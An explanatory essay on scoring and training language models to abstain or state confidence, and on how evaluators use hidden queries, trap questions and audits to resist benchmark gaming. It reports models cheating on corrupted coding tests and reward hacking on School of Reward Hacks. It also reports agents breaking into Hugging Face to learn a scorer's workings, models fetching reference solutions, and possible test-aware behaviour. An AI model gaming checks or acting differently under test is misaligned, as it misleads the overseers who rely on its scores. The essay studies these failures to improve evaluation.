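*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, answering earns more on average than refusing only when the chance of being right is above a threshold of (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds. The reward also includes the share of facts in the model's reasoning that the evidence supports. The published formula adds this term to every response, but Amatya and colleagues describe it as applying only to wrong answers. Under their description, a wrong answer after fully supported reasoning would earn 0 instead of −1, and the threshold would fall to one half.

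Ren and colleagues report that their training cut the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 20 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The percentages correspond to these counts for the 300 test questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| After training | 5 | 173 | 122 |

The number of right answers did not change. Fewer false answers benefit users, but the model still attempted 178 questions and got 173 wrong, even though its reward favoured refusing unless it was at least two-thirds sure. When Amatya and colleagues skipped the initial imitation stage in one run, refusals reached 96.8%, which may be close to what this reward favours for a model that knows so few answers.

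### How the choice of score picks the winner

The table compares strategies on the same 100 questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The last column subtracts 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | −60 |
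| Abstains when unsure | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 85% | 25 |
| Answers only when certain | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | – | 0 |

The model that answers every question scores highest on accuracy, the one that answers ten scores highest on accuracy on attempted questions, and the one that abstains when unsure has the highest penalised score. A developer could truthfully advertise any of these three models as the best by choosing the measure.

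Evaluators also have to choose the size of the penalty. With a penalty of k per wrong answer, the model that abstains when unsure scores 55 − 10k and the one that answers everything scores 60 − 40k, so the first scores higher when k exceeds 1/6. When k exceeds 4.5, the model that answers only ten questions scores higher than both. No single penalty suits every use, because the harm from an error varies. Publishing the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers apply their own penalty.

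### What a penalty does in training

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with such penalties, using a method called Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. These scores set the confidence threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ). They trained a separate copy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty and tested each copy on 2,538 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

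| Penalty (λ) | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors per 100 but also removed 19 right answers. The higher penalty is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. The results may look slightly too good, because the team used the same problems to choose which saved copy of each model to report.

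Higher accuracy on attempted problems doesn't show that the model declined the right ones. Mohamadi and colleagues checked this by measuring how often the model trained without a penalty was right on the problems that each cautious model mostly declined. It was right on 33.6% of attempts at the 154 problems that the penalty-1 model avoided, compared with 88.5% overall, so most of those abstentions avoided a wrong answer. On the 878 problems that the penalty-10 model avoided, it was right 75.2% of the time. Most of those abstentions therefore withheld an answer that would have been correct, though 75.2% is still below the 91% threshold.

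Abstention was less well targeted on medical questions, where the team trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Without a penalty, the model correctly answered 50.1% of one set of multiple-choice questions, and 37.6% of those that the penalty-1 model declined.

Abstentions can also disappear when a user asks again. On a set of logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained 19.5% of the time. When researchers repeated each question until the model answered, up to 64 times, abstentions fell to 0.5% and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Wrong answers also rose, from about 3% to 7%. A test that asks each question once would miss those extra errors, which matter in a product with a "try again" button.

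### When abstaining becomes permanent

In the logic puzzles, each inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who does which. On one hard puzzle, the model trained without a penalty for wrong answers was right on 40.6% of attempts and wrong on 48.4%. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on 70.3% of attempts, and with a penalty of 5 it abstained every time. Always abstaining was the best policy under that reward, because a penalty of 5 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 83%.

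Other abstentions reduced the model's reward. The penalty-10 model abstained on 71.9% of its attempts at another puzzle, which the model without a penalty solved every time. In one of these abstentions, it followed the same reasoning as the model without a penalty but stopped one step before the solution.

A model can learn to abstain on nearly every question because it is too inaccurate to gain by answering, or because training missed a better policy. On the medical questions, the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 99.6% of the time. None of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy needed to outscore abstention, even on the questions they chose to answer, so declining was close to the best it could do. On the puzzles, training with a penalty of 20 also led to universal abstention, which scores 0. Yet the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 per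 puzzle even if each error were penalized by 20, so the same model could have learned a much better policy.

*KARL* (2026) explains how training can get stuck like this. Many reinforcement learning methods sample several responses to the same question and compare each one with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Six are wrong and earn −1, and two are abstentions and earn 0. The abstentions have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. If wrong answers earned 0 and abstentions only 0.05, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. So on any question the model never gets right, even a tiny reward for abstaining strongly pushes it towards abstention. If Zhang and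 colleagues scaled rewards in this way, this may be why a reward of 0.05 was enough to make their search agent decline almost everything.

When all eight responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the penalty's pull toward the original model also fades when every response is an abstention. The model can recover while it still gives some answers. The penalty-10 puzzle model declined 97% of easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only 10% by step 300.

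Two remedies change the reward during training. *KARL* first lets the model explore what it can answer, then teaches it when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's chance p of answering each question correctly and set the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p. Abstaining earns 0.8 on a question the model would get right 20% of the time, and 0.1 on one it would get right 90% of the time. If the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, the reward for abstaining falls and can become negative. The estimate of p needs to be independent of the model's current answers, or the model could raise its reward for abstaining by getting worse.

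### Penalties stated in the prompt

The proposal to put thresholds in a test's instructions can work only if models act on them. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximise their expected score. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions under any penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

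The response was stronger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100. On a school mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

Training a model on stated penalties helped only a little. The team trained one model on mathematics with a penalty, stated in the prompt, that varied between 0 and 10. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the varying ones, did slightly better overall. This suggests the first model had mostly learned to treat every question as if it carried the average penalty.

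These results don't refute the case for explicit thresholds. If major benchmarks adopted them, developers would have a reason to train models to respond to them. For now, a poor score on such a test could mean that a model's confidence is poorly calibrated or that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the stated penalty. Running the test at several thresholds would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that doesn't adjust will give the same answers at every threshold.

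### Testing abstention on matched questions

Some questions cannot be answered by any model. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without mentioning its weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. For three of the datasets, they copied answerable mathematics and science questions and removed the necessary context from each copy, so a model should answer the original and abstain on the copy.

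The main measures are abstention recall and abstention precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. The table applies both to 100 answerable questions and an unanswerable copy of each.

| Model | Abstains on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
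| Always abstains | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Finds half the unanswerable questions | 0 | 50 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Finds most of them, with some mistakes | 10 | 80 | 80% | 89% | 84% |

On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstains has perfect recall and the same F1 as a model that abstains on half the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. Reporting the abstention rate separately for each half distinguishes the two models. The difference between the rates is 0 for the first model and 50 points for the second. Reports should also include accuracy on the answerable questions, since a model could answer all of them incorrectly.

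Kirichenko and colleagues mostly report recall, because the models they tested rarely abstained when they should have answered. Recall is a reasonable way to describe those models, but it would be a poor training target on its own. Removing the context from a matched question also makes it shorter, so a model trained on such pairs could learn to abstain on short questions without checking whether anything is missing. Replacing the missing detail with an irrelevant one of the same length would make this shortcut harder to learn.

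*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores don't describe current systems. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and allowing more reasoning generally raised accuracy but reduced abstention further. In the Tülu 3 family, the stage of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers also lowered abstention recall. Both results fit the argument that right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. A judge model identified the abstentions in *AbstentionBench* and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

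### A benchmark with a penalty

Questions that have an answer test something else, which is whether a model abstains when it lacks the knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is

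index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so answering improves the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%, although the prompt doesn't state this threshold. Partly correct answers score 0, the same as abstentions. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right.

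The results at the benchmark's launch in November 2025 show the same split as the invented strategies. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
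| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of these four models. Their developers have all since released newer models. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have had a hallucination rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that it would have ranked fourth on the index among the 36 models tested. No real model came close to doing this, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Adding this program to every ranking would be an easy safeguard, because it would show what score a model could get without knowing anything.

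### Scoring stated confidence

An abstention applies the same threshold for every user, while a stated confidence lets each user choose one. To reward a model for stating its confidence honestly, an evaluator needs a suitable scoring rule. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, call a rule proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected loss. A common example is the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

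Brier loss = (q − x)²

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the first is smallest when q = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.24 if it states 60% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

Small changes to the rule can remove this property. If the loss were |q − x|, the same model's expected loss would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so training on that rule would encourage overconfidence.

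A proper scoring rule encourages honest statements of confidence, but it doesn't discourage deliberately wrong answers. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence has a Brier loss of zero. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

Calibration is also a poor measure of whether confidence helps a user choose between answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers are more likely to be right. A second model might assign 90% confidence to 60 answers and get 54 right, then assign 15% to the other 40 and get 6 right. It is also perfectly calibrated and has the same total of 60 right, but its average Brier loss is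 0.105, compared with 0.24 for the first.

### Calibration measures that reward exaggerated doubt

Qiao and Zhao prove that some calibration measures reward a forecaster for overstating its uncertainty. One of them, U-Calibration, is the largest regret that any user acting on the forecasts could have, where regret is how much worse the user did than if the forecaster had always given the single best fixed probability. Each user's loss follows a proper scoring rule, which on its own gives the forecaster no incentive to misstate its probabilities, but choosing the worst-off user after the results are in removes that protection.

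For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers that each have a 90% chance of being right and 100 that each have a 10% chance, and it states these chances as its confidence. By bad luck, only 86 of the first group turn out to be right, along with 10 of the second. A user who acts on answers with a stated confidence above 88% would have relied on the first group and done slightly worse than by ignoring every answer. If the model had stated 75% instead of 90%, this user would have ignored every answer and had no regret. A user with a threshold of 70% would have acted on the first group at either stated confidence and done better than by ignoring every answer.

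Understating confidence therefore protects the model's score from bad luck. Users with high thresholds lose good answers, but the measure doesn't count this loss because they wouldn't have received those answers under a constant forecast either. Qiao and Zhao show that over T independent events, an honest forecaster's expected error can grow at least in proportion to √T, while the best strategic forecaster's error shrinks towards zero exponentially fast.

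Their alternative, step calibration error, adds up the differences between outcomes and forecasts for all forecasts at or below a cut-off α, and takes the largest total over all cut-offs:

step error = largest value over α of |Σ (x − q)|, summing over forecasts with q ≤ α

In the example, honest forecasts of 90% and 10% have a step error of 4. If the model moves them to 75% and 25%, the second group alone contributes |10 − 25|, and the error rises to 15. Averaging this measure over random subsets of the events makes honesty close to the best strategy when events are independent. But Qiao and Zhao prove that, in general, no measure can give small errors to good forecasts, limit every user's regret and always reward honesty. The conflict largely disappears if small random variations affect the true probabilities.

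This result concerns forecasters who know the true probabilities, and nobody has shown that language models exploit it. It matters if a developer trains on a calibration measure or uses one to choose between models. The Brier score is safer for both uses because it scores each forecast separately.

### Training on a proper score

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to give an answer and then a numerical confidence, with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score. With equal weight on the two parts, the reward is

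R = x − (q − x)²

If the model honestly states its confidence p, its expected reward is p². The expected reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero reward.

This reward can be derived from the threshold scores. Multiplying the score at threshold t by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. If the model answers whenever q exceeds t, its average rescaled score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is xq − q²/2, which is half of R. The reward therefore trains one model for every threshold at once, whereas Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each.

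Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two methods on the mathematics problems. They trained one model to state its confidence and counted an answer as an abstention if its confidence was below the threshold for a given penalty. With no penalty, the methods performed about equally. With a penalty of 1, the confidence model was right on 87.3% of attempts and wrong on 7.4%, compared with 87.6% and 6.3% for the model trained for that penalty. With a penalty of 10, both were wrong on less than 3%, but the confidence model was right on 42.7% and the model trained for that penalty was right on 62.9%.

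The comparison covers one small model, and the team that ran it had developed one of the two methods. The lower coverage at high thresholds probably reflects imprecise confidence. Many correct answers fell below the 91% threshold, and raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, which suggests that the model's stated confidence seldom fell between those values.

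## Hidden test queries and audits of the measure

A high score on any of these measures means little if the developer has prepared the model for the test. Hidden test queries, which the developer hasn't seen or the model can't recognise as a test, make such preparation harder. They don't help when the measure is easy to game, because padding an answer works just as well on hidden queries. An evaluator can audit the measure for such weaknesses by scoring strategies that require no knowledge, or by checking whether a model behaves differently when the prompt reveals the grading rule.

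### What hidden queries detect

A private question set is an ordinary test whose questions the evaluator keeps secret. A model that scores much higher on public questions than on equally hard private ones has probably learned the public questions, or habits that happen to suit them.

A trap question is about something that doesn't exist, such as a clinical trial that nobody ran. Any description of the trial's results must be false, so the evaluator can spot a failure without researching the subject. But a model that declines to answer anything will pass every trap question, so the test also needs similar questions about things that do exist.

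Auditors can send unannounced queries to a public product from an ordinary account, worded as a user might word them. These queries can reveal a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. The gap may arise because the model recognises tests or because the company tested a different version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena was not guaranteed to match the one available to the public.

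### Building a trap question

The hard part of writing a trap question is making sure its subject doesn't exist. Suppose an evaluator invents a paper called "Decaffeinated coffee and overnight blood pressure in lighthouse keepers" and asks a model for its main finding. If a very similar paper exists, the evaluator could mistake a correct answer for a fabrication.

Naboulsi checked every invented work in two ways. The first was a search of Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed, which index scholarly papers, and CourtListener, which holds court decisions. The search used fuzzy matching, which tolerates up to three single-character changes in a title, and any partial match led to the work being rejected. This catches misspellings and small variations, but not a real paper that describes the same study in other words.

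To catch those, Naboulsi used SPECTER, a model that represents each paper as a vector, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for papers on similar subjects. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. Naboulsi rejected any candidate that scored 0.85 or higher against any of the top five results of a title search.

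This cut-off rejected all 30 pairs of known near-duplicates, the least similar of which scored 0.912. It also rejected three of six pairs of related but different papers, so it discards some usable candidates. Replacing them takes extra time but does not make the test invalid. The calibration sample is small, though, and a check that missed 9% of near-duplicates would still have a 6% chance of catching 30 in a row.

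Similarity scores also cannot reveal a work that none of the databases lists. Naboulsi left out state courts because CourtListener does not cover all of their unreported decisions. A trap can also become invalid if someone later publishes the missing study, so an evaluator should repeat the search before each use.

The best reply to the lighthouse question might explain that no such paper seems to exist and then cite a real trial of decaffeinated coffee. Scoring every citation as a failure would penalise that reply. Naboulsi's scoring avoids this by checking whether each cited work exists, but it could pass a reply that presents a real, unrelated paper as the one the user asked about.

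Programming tests can contain similar traps. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) corrupts the tests for coding tasks so that a model can pass only by cheating, such as by writing special answers for the faulty tests into its program. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B twice on each of 30 of these tasks, and it cheated in 27% of the runs. It solved 75% of the original tasks. Like questions about real works, the original tasks would reveal whether a model avoided cheating only by giving up.

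### How many queries an evaluator needs

If a model fails on a share f of queries, the chance that n independent queries will catch at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a model's failure rate is 2%, an evaluator who runs 150 queries has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.98^150 is about 0.05. If 150 queries produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 2%. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the evaluator would need almost 3,000 queries.

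The formula holds only if the evaluator recognises every failure. A checker that caught only 78% of them, as Naboulsi's did with fabricated citations, would lower the chance from 95% to just over 90%. Similar queries can lower it much further. If the 150 queries were 15 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model failed either all or none of the rewordings of each question, the chance would fall to 18%.

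Catching a failure is also much easier than measuring how often failures happen. One failure in 150 queries is compatible with any rate from almost zero to about 3.7%.

Comparing public and private scores requires larger samples. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 public questions right and 74% of 500 private ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) ≈ 0.027

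The gap of 0.06 is about 2.3 standard errors. If the model's true accuracy were the same on both kinds of question, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the private questions may be harder. The best safeguard is to write all 1,000 questions together and choose at random which half to publish. If it's too late for that, the evaluator can test a model whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If that model scores 71% on the public set and 65% on the private one, the six-point gap probably reflects difficulty. If it scores 68% on both, difficulty is a poor explanation for the original gap. Even then, the original gap is not evidence of intent, because public questions can enter a model's training text by accident.

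### How secrecy wears out

To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company that runs it. On Chatbot Arena, some companies receive far more data this way than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Such data are useful for training. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set with the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment measures the benefit of practising on similar questions, not of memorising the test itself. A private test can therefore lose some of its value even if only the style of its questions becomes known. (Some of the paper's authors have a stake in the matter, as they disclose, because they had submitted models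 of their own to the leaderboard.)

Answers can also leak during a test if the model can search the web. According to Naboulsi, the company Artificial Analysis began in August 2026 to give zero to attempts it found to be reward hacking on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in its index of coding agents. Its criteria for reward hacking include fetching a reference solution from the web, but it has published no figures on how often models do this.

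Naboulsi limits leaks by releasing the 900 questions in tiers. It gives the public and researchers smaller subsets and reserves the full set for review and reproduction. The public set can also be compared later with the mostly private one.

Even a secret question can look like a test, because benchmark questions are often tidier than real ones, demand a fixed answer format and arrive in large batches. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing answer keys. The incident is weak evidence about citations because the agents had powerful tools, but it is a good reason not to assume that models treat tests like ordinary use.

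An evaluator can look for such a difference by asking the same questions in benchmark format and in the style of real users. Suppose a model fabricates a citation in 0.5% of answers to the first version and 4% of answers to the second. With 150 queries of each kind, the evaluator would have a 53% chance of catching at least one fabrication in benchmark format and a 99.8% chance in the users' style. A gap like this shows that the benchmark gives a poor estimate of how often users will get a fabricated citation. It doesn't prove that the model recognised the test, since the wording may also have changed how hard the questions were.

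### Repeated scoring

A private test can become unreliable even if nobody sees its questions, because every score reveals something about the answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They then selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the test set but could do no better than 50% on new data. The test score was too high because they had used the test set both to choose the attributes and to score the classifier. A developer who tries many changes to a prompt and keeps those that raise the private score makes the same mistake.

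*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competition leaderboards. Suppose a private test has 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a source supports a claim. An attacker submits 100 sheets of random answers, keeps those that get at least half the questions right, and combines them by majority vote. These sheets match the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The combined sheet should score about 60% on the test, although its answers to new questions would be no better than coin flips. With k submissions and n questions, the score inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n).

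Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the best so far is 74% and the margin is two points, a version that gets 75.5% right receives 74% again, while one that gets 76.5% right receives 76%, after rounding. Small lucky gains therefore produce no feedback, and each new best raises the score that the next version must beat.

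Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For a test with 500 questions (n), going from 10 submissions (k) to 1,000 raises this bound by only about 15%, while √(k/n) becomes ten times as large. But the bound is loose, allowing an error of about 26 percentage points at 10 submissions even without its constant factor. A simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels is better evidence that the method works. The ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's scores stayed about as accurate as one would expect for the best of that many random submissions.

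Real competitors may do less damage than this attacker. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Little overfitting had occurred, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors who only check whether a new version clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

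*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant has several accounts, the number of questions the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that submits models under different names could have the same effect.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, suits an evaluator who has both a public and a private set. A program compares a model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program only confirms the public score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the private score with random noise added. With a threshold of four points, the program would probably report a figure near 74% for the model that scored 80% on the public set and 74% on the private set, but it would only confirm the public score of a model that scored 80% and 78%.

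Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the experiment with random labels, but the experiment used lower settings than the mathematical guarantee requires. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of cases in which the scores differ by more than the threshold. Once a developer reaches that limit, the evaluator needs a new set of questions.

### Choosing the best of many submissions

Publishing only the best of many versions, as some companies did on Chatbot Arena, inflates a result even if the company learns nothing from earlier scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta there in one month before the release of Llama 4.

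On a private test of 500 questions, 27 versions with a true accuracy of 74% each would produce a top score of about 78% if their errors were independent. Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so the top score would usually be inflated by less. Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n) for k submissions and n questions, even if the participant fixes every submission in advance. Evaluators therefore have to use more questions, limit the number of submissions or disclose all of them.

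*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time per company. Disclosure lets readers see how many attempts the company made, but it doesn't remove the luck from the top score. A simpler correction is to score the chosen version again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

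### What outsiders lose when a test is secret

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding the evaluator's mistakes, such as a wrong answer key or a trap question about a supposedly invented paper that turns out to exist. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, which it defines as organisations that hide some or all of the evaluation process. The definition covers both public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena and companies such as Scale AI that write their own questions. An evaluator that sells other services to the companies it ranks may also have a conflict of interest, and secrecy makes any favouritism hard to detect.

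Even a careful question set can contain mistakes, as Naboulsi's study shows. All questions about real works were supposed to concern publications from before 2023, so that these works could have been in every model's training data, but one filter lacked the date limit and let through 45 later court decisions. Naboulsi replaced them, kept the original file and recorded a cryptographic hash of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Readers can therefore compare the two versions and confirm which questions the study used.

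Evaluators can also publish a hash of a private test before testing any model, so that they can later prove they didn't change the questions to suit a result. A hash doesn't show whether the questions are any good, so independent reviewers should also inspect a random sample. By the earlier arithmetic, if a reviewer checks 150 randomly chosen questions and finds no faults, the share of faulty questions is probably below 2%. Someone other than the evaluator should draw the sample, after the evaluator has published the hash.

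Retiring a set and publishing it in full gives outsiders the most information, but the evaluator then has to write another, equally hard set. Trap questions are fairly easy to replace because a program can do most of the checking. Expert questions on law or medicine take much more work, which gives evaluators a reason to keep using the old ones after they have started to leak.

### Scoring trivial strategies

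Before adopting a measure, an evaluator should find out how well a system can score without answering the questions. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every question. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, three popular benchmarks that use judge models. The AlpacaEval figure includes a correction for answer length, a known bias, but this did not protect the benchmark from a different trick.

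The paper describes its experiments as mainly a proof of concept. Anyone reading the answers would notice they were all the same, but the paper warns that an adversary could use language models to write less obvious ones. An audit should therefore include responses designed to fool the judge as well as simple ones, such as a blank answer.

Other useful strategies include declining every question, repeating one true fact, copying the top search result and attaching the same ten references to every answer. Ramprasad and Wallace used a stock phrase to test summary measures in this way, and an evaluator can test a ranking by adding a program that always replies "I don't know". If such a strategy scores close to real systems, a high score is not evidence of reliability, and the evaluator needs to change the measure or combine it with another that the strategy fails.

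Where a trivial strategy earns a moderate score, the evaluator can report how much of the remaining range a system covers:

adjusted score = (score − trivial score) / (perfect score − trivial score)

Naboulsi's citation checker has an adjusted score of 0.67 on the easier of its two samples and 0.38 on the harder one, measured against a baseline that always answers "real".

Checkers need the same scrutiny as the models they grade. Naboulsi describes two audits of agent benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks. In one, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks and built working exploits that passed tasks without solving them. In the other, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks with hand-written scoring programs, found that 16% were open to exploitation, and strengthened the programs. Hand-written rules can therefore be gamed even when they check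 concrete results, such as whether code runs.

An audit can also examine answers that passed. According to Naboulsi's account of another 2026 preprint, Ren and colleagues looked for "solution hacking" on science benchmarks, where a model reaches a correct answer through an invalid shortcut, such as trying out possible answers instead of deriving one. The rate was 2.2% on easy questions and 37.4% on the hardest. Their detector missed 39% of the cases that experts had confirmed, so the true rates are probably higher. To audit citations in the same way, a reviewer would open the sources behind a sample of high-scoring answers.

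No audit can cover every strategy, and reinforcement learning may find one that nobody thought to test. An evaluator could therefore also train a small model using only the proposed measure as the reward, then inspect what it learns. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned models to write trivial and repetitive biographies, but they chose those tricks in advance.

### Stating or withholding the grading rule

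Another audit compares a model's answers to prompts that reveal the grading rule with its answers to prompts that don't mention one. In this invented example, an evaluator asks 200 health questions in three versions and gets the following results.

| Rule stated in the prompt | Citations per answer | Citations that support a claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| An examiner will mark the spelling | 2.1 | 1.6 |
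| An examiner will count the citations | 6.0 | 1.8 |

Telling the model that citations count adds four citations per answer, but only 0.2 of them support anything. The model can evidently raise the count without raising support. The spelling version shows that this isn't just a reaction to the mention of an examiner. For a similar purpose, Naboulsi asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

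*School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues published in 2025, provides simple, harmless tasks for such tests, with grading methods that are easy to exploit. When Meek and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B 309 of its natural-language prompts, a judge model classed 42% of the answers as reward hacking and 54% as honest and complete. A model might give some of the same answers without being told the grading method, so the 42% figure alone does not show that stating the method caused the hacking. Running each prompt again without the grading method would show how much difference it makes.

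The same experiment shows why such a test needs more than one measure. Meek and colleagues tried to reduce hacking by steering, or altering the model's internal activations as it writes. The strongest setting cut hacking from 42% to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. An evaluator who counted only hacks would have credited the model for the degenerate answers.

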